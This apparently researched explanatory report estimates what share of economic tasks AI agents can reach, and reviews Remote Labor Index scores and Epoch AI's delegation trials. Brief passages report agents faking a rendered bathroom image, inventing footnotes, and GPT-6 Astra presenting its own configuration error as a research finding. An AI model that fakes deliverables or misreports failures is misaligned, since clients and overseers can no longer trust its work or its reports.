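The property manager's week is a useful check. Task labels mark 32 of the 40 hours as digital, so D = 0.80. The labels miss the inspector's visit (two hours) and the post and keys (one hour). A hired helper can handle the post and keys, so the agent loses only two of the 32 hours, and p = 0.0625. The property company is a legal person, so i = 0. The helper and the electronic lock cover all eight hours labelled as physical, so h = 1. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.9375 + 0.20 = 95%, which matches an hour-by-hour count. Putting all three missed hours into p would give 92.5%, because the formula cannot add back the hour of post and keys once p has removed it.

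### An agent with a principal and one without

For the whole economy, D is 0.34, from Barnett's count of O*NET tasks. Every other input below is an illustrative assumption.

| | With a principal | Without a principal |
|---|---|---|
| D, digital share of tasks | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| p, unlisted acts in person | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| i, legal person needed | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| h, physical work obtainable | 0.05 | 0.01 |
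| Digital part of reach, D(1 − p)(1 − i) | 30.7% | 19.4% |
| Physical part of reach, (1 − D)h | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Reach | 34% | 20% |

With a principal, i is small because the company signs contracts and pays bills. The remaining obstacles are mostly websites that block agents and people who insist on dealing with a human. The value of h is low because most physical work, such as ward nursing or restaurant cooking, needs regular staff on site.

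The two deductions remove 3.3 points and hired help adds 3.3, so the errors cancel and reach equals the starting figure. This depends on the inputs, and if the starting figure were 56%, the higher of the two task-level figures, h would have to be about 12% for the errors to cancel. Even when the totals match, they cover different work, since about a tenth of the agent's 34% is physical work done by hired people or machines.

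Without a principal, reach falls to 20%, and that estimate is generous because it assumes the agent can find buyers for 60% of the digital work that doesn't need somebody on site. But nearly all such work already has an employer or client, who would become the agent's principal by handing it over. If i were 0.90, reach would be about 4%.

Both results are shares of tasks because D is a share of tasks. Weighting by pay might raise D to about 43%, which would put reach with a principal at about 42%.

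### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values for an agent with a principal. Only the range for D comes from published estimates.

| Input | Range | Reach | Evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.34 to 0.56 | 34% to 53% | Two studies of nearly the same task list |
| h | 0 to 0.25 | 31% to 47% | Online listings and a few trials |
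| i | 0 to 0.20 | 36% to 29% | Ratings of regulatory barriers, which cover more than signatures |
| p | 0 to 0.25 | 36% to 28% | Surveys of where people work, which don't show what they do there |

D has the largest effect on reach. One extra point of D raises reach by 0.85 points, compared with 0.66 for a point of h. An extra point of p or i lowers reach by only 0.32, because p and i apply to the digital third of the work, while h applies to the physical two thirds.

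The evidence for h is the weakest. Listings on RentAHuman don't show what share of physical work an agent could buy by the job. A better estimate would count the physical tasks in O*NET that people already sell by the job to absent customers who can check the result remotely. Until somebody does this, h could plausibly be several times higher or close to zero.

Reach is 20% if all four inputs are at their least favourable values and 67% if all are at their most favourable. Multiplying p and i assumes that the two obstacles are unrelated, but this assumption hardly affects the result. If the obstacles always affected the same tasks, reach in the first case would be only 1.6 points higher.

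### What the Remote Labor Index tests

The formula counts a digital task if a person can do it through a computer, so it describes what a sufficiently capable agent could do. Today's agents may do many of those tasks badly. The best direct evidence on the quality of their work comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 freelance projects assembled by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

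The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers, and removed about a third. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The 358 people they recruited had completed an average of 89 jobs on the platform. The researchers kept 240 projects in 23 categories, drawn from the 550 these freelancers supplied and some found elsewhere.

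Each project consists of a brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. One project was to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another was to produce bathroom designs based on a floor plan and photographs. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The 240 projects took more than 6,000 hours in total.

The rules for choosing projects left out several kinds of remote work:

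| Excluded work | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Physical work | Local photography |
| Contact with the client | Tutoring |
| Teamwork | Project management |
| Use of the client's live systems | Testing a client's website |
| Open-ended jobs | Long-term contractor roles |
| Work that takes time to evaluate | Search engine optimisation |
| Work that a web browser can't display | Desktop applications |
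| Most legal work | Personal information in the files |
| Content writing and related categories | AI could already do many of the projects |

Client contact, teamwork and physical work are therefore missing, although they take up much of an ordinary remote employee's week. Excluding writing probably lowers the scores, because agents would have passed many of those projects. The paper's final categories also omit bookkeeping, even though the rules allowed it. Most of the projects involve design, video, audio or architecture, so the index is weak evidence of how agents would handle an accountant's invoices.

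#### How people judged the work

Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. If the professional's version had a small flaw, the evaluators allowed the agent a similar one. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that passed.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes on average. The researchers also rechecked every pass and a random sample of 50 projects. In the sample, they found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected. Those figures come from 2025, when many failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A client today would probably need longer to check an agent's work, especially without a professional's version to compare it with.

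Software could not replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. It passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of the finished room, and its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is difficult for AI agents.

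### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date of results | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, the margin of error from chance alone is about six points either side of 41.3%, far smaller than the gap between Fable 5.2 and the others.

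The rise reflects both better models and a more generous set-up. In 2025 agents generally had an hour or less per project and used an average of $2.34 of computing. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing cost more. Under this newer set-up, Fable 5 passed about two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, so the set-up change cannot explain the whole increase.

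Higher spending also makes the comparison with freelancers less favourable to the agent. An agent that uses its full $150 costs three quarters as much as the median freelancer, whether or not the client accepts the result. At that spending, computing could cost about $950 per accepted project with a 15.8% pass rate, or about $360 with a 41.3% pass rate.

The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professionals had taken, and found that the agents' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take people hours. METR's 27-hour time horizon for software tasks therefore cannot be used to predict which freelance projects an agent will pass.

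### Why freelance projects suit the comparison

Among human workers, a freelancer on Upwork is about the closest match to a software-only agent. Both receive a brief and some files, work alone and send files back. For this reason, Scale AI chose freelance work as the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

In the formula, the selection rules make p close to zero, because nobody has to visit a site or ask a colleague to look at a shelf. They also make i close to zero. The researchers hand over the project, so the agent doesn't have to win a contract, prove its identity or receive payment. If it fails, it is usually because its work is poor or it has trouble with the software.

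Even here, the agents in 2025 were instructed not to ask any questions, while a freelancer who is unsure about a floor plan can usually write to the client. The differences are much larger for a remote employee, because so much of the job consists of the questions, meetings and favours that the rules exclude. The human comparison therefore works well for designing a logo or an animation, but less well for the job of a network administrator who depends on somebody in the building.

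### Epoch AI's attempts to hand over its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on work closer to an employee's. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The agents failed all three:

- A copy of an interactive website for an economic model looked convincing but gave wrong results.
- An article still had so many errors after about forty comments from Ho that rewriting it from scratch was easier.
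- Moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site ended with invented footnotes.

The last task was mostly copying and formatting, and usually took Ho about two hours. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho thought agents had an even chance of managing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028.

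Epoch AI then built a larger test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. It gave each of six models about as much context as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It thus supplied the access that a principal normally provides. But the models had one attempt and no human help, whereas a new employee could ask a colleague.

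The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that "a 65% score is still a failed task", since Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

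The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement, such as deciding what a chart should leave out. Both newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

The test also gets harder as agents improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of the group's work agents can do. The 11 tasks come from one small research organisation, so the results may not apply to offices with more routine work.

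### Common mistakes and their signs

Four mistakes are common when people turn such figures into an estimate.

#### Counting physical tasks twice

A large value of p often indicates this mistake. For example, teleworkers work one third of their hours away from home. Setting p to one third for that reason would lower reach in the first case from 34% to about 25%, even though D already excludes the listed physical tasks in those hours and much of the remaining work is desk work.

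#### Treating reach as replacement

An estimate makes this mistake if it gives a single percentage and leaves out the hours that people still work. In the first case, the agent does 30.7% of the work. If people spend a tenth as long checking that work as they used to spend doing it, the share of human time replaced is about 28%, before counting the extra time hired helpers need.

Employment also depends on what people do once AI takes over part of their work. Ho expected that if AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The job would continue, with follow-up questions as the new bottleneck.

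Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by only about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Price became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work. However, Siddiq and Zhang's data are weak evidence about what clients will do now, because the data end before agents' scores on freelance projects rose from about 4% to 41%.

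#### Ignoring whether there is a principal

Using one figure to answer two different questions is a sign of this error. A forecast of how many tasks companies could hand over to an AI should use 34%, the figure for an AI with a principal, meaning a company or person behind it. An estimate of how an AI could support itself without a principal should start from 20% or less. The opposite error is to conclude that an accounting firm can't use an AI to process invoices because the AI can't open a bank account.

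#### Reading a success rate as a share of the economy

People usually make this mistake by following a test score with words such as "of remote work" or "of jobs". The 41.3% is a share of 240 projects, which the researchers did not weight by how many people do each kind of work. Multiplying it by the 34% of tasks that are digital, to get 14%, does not give the share of the economy's work that AI can do today, because it applies a pass rate for animations and floor plans to payroll, customer service and tax returns.

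GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the test. Epoch AI reports that it matched industry experts on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of digital office tasks. The same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. Neither result measures the economy, and the 65% from Epoch AI's own tasks is even further from doing so. That figure is the share of requirements met within tasks, so an agent could score 65% without finishing any task acceptably.

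To estimate how many of its manager's 29 digital hours an agent can take over now, a property company should test the agent on the company's own rent accounts, letters and claims. It should then weight the pass rate for each kind of work by the hours that work takes.
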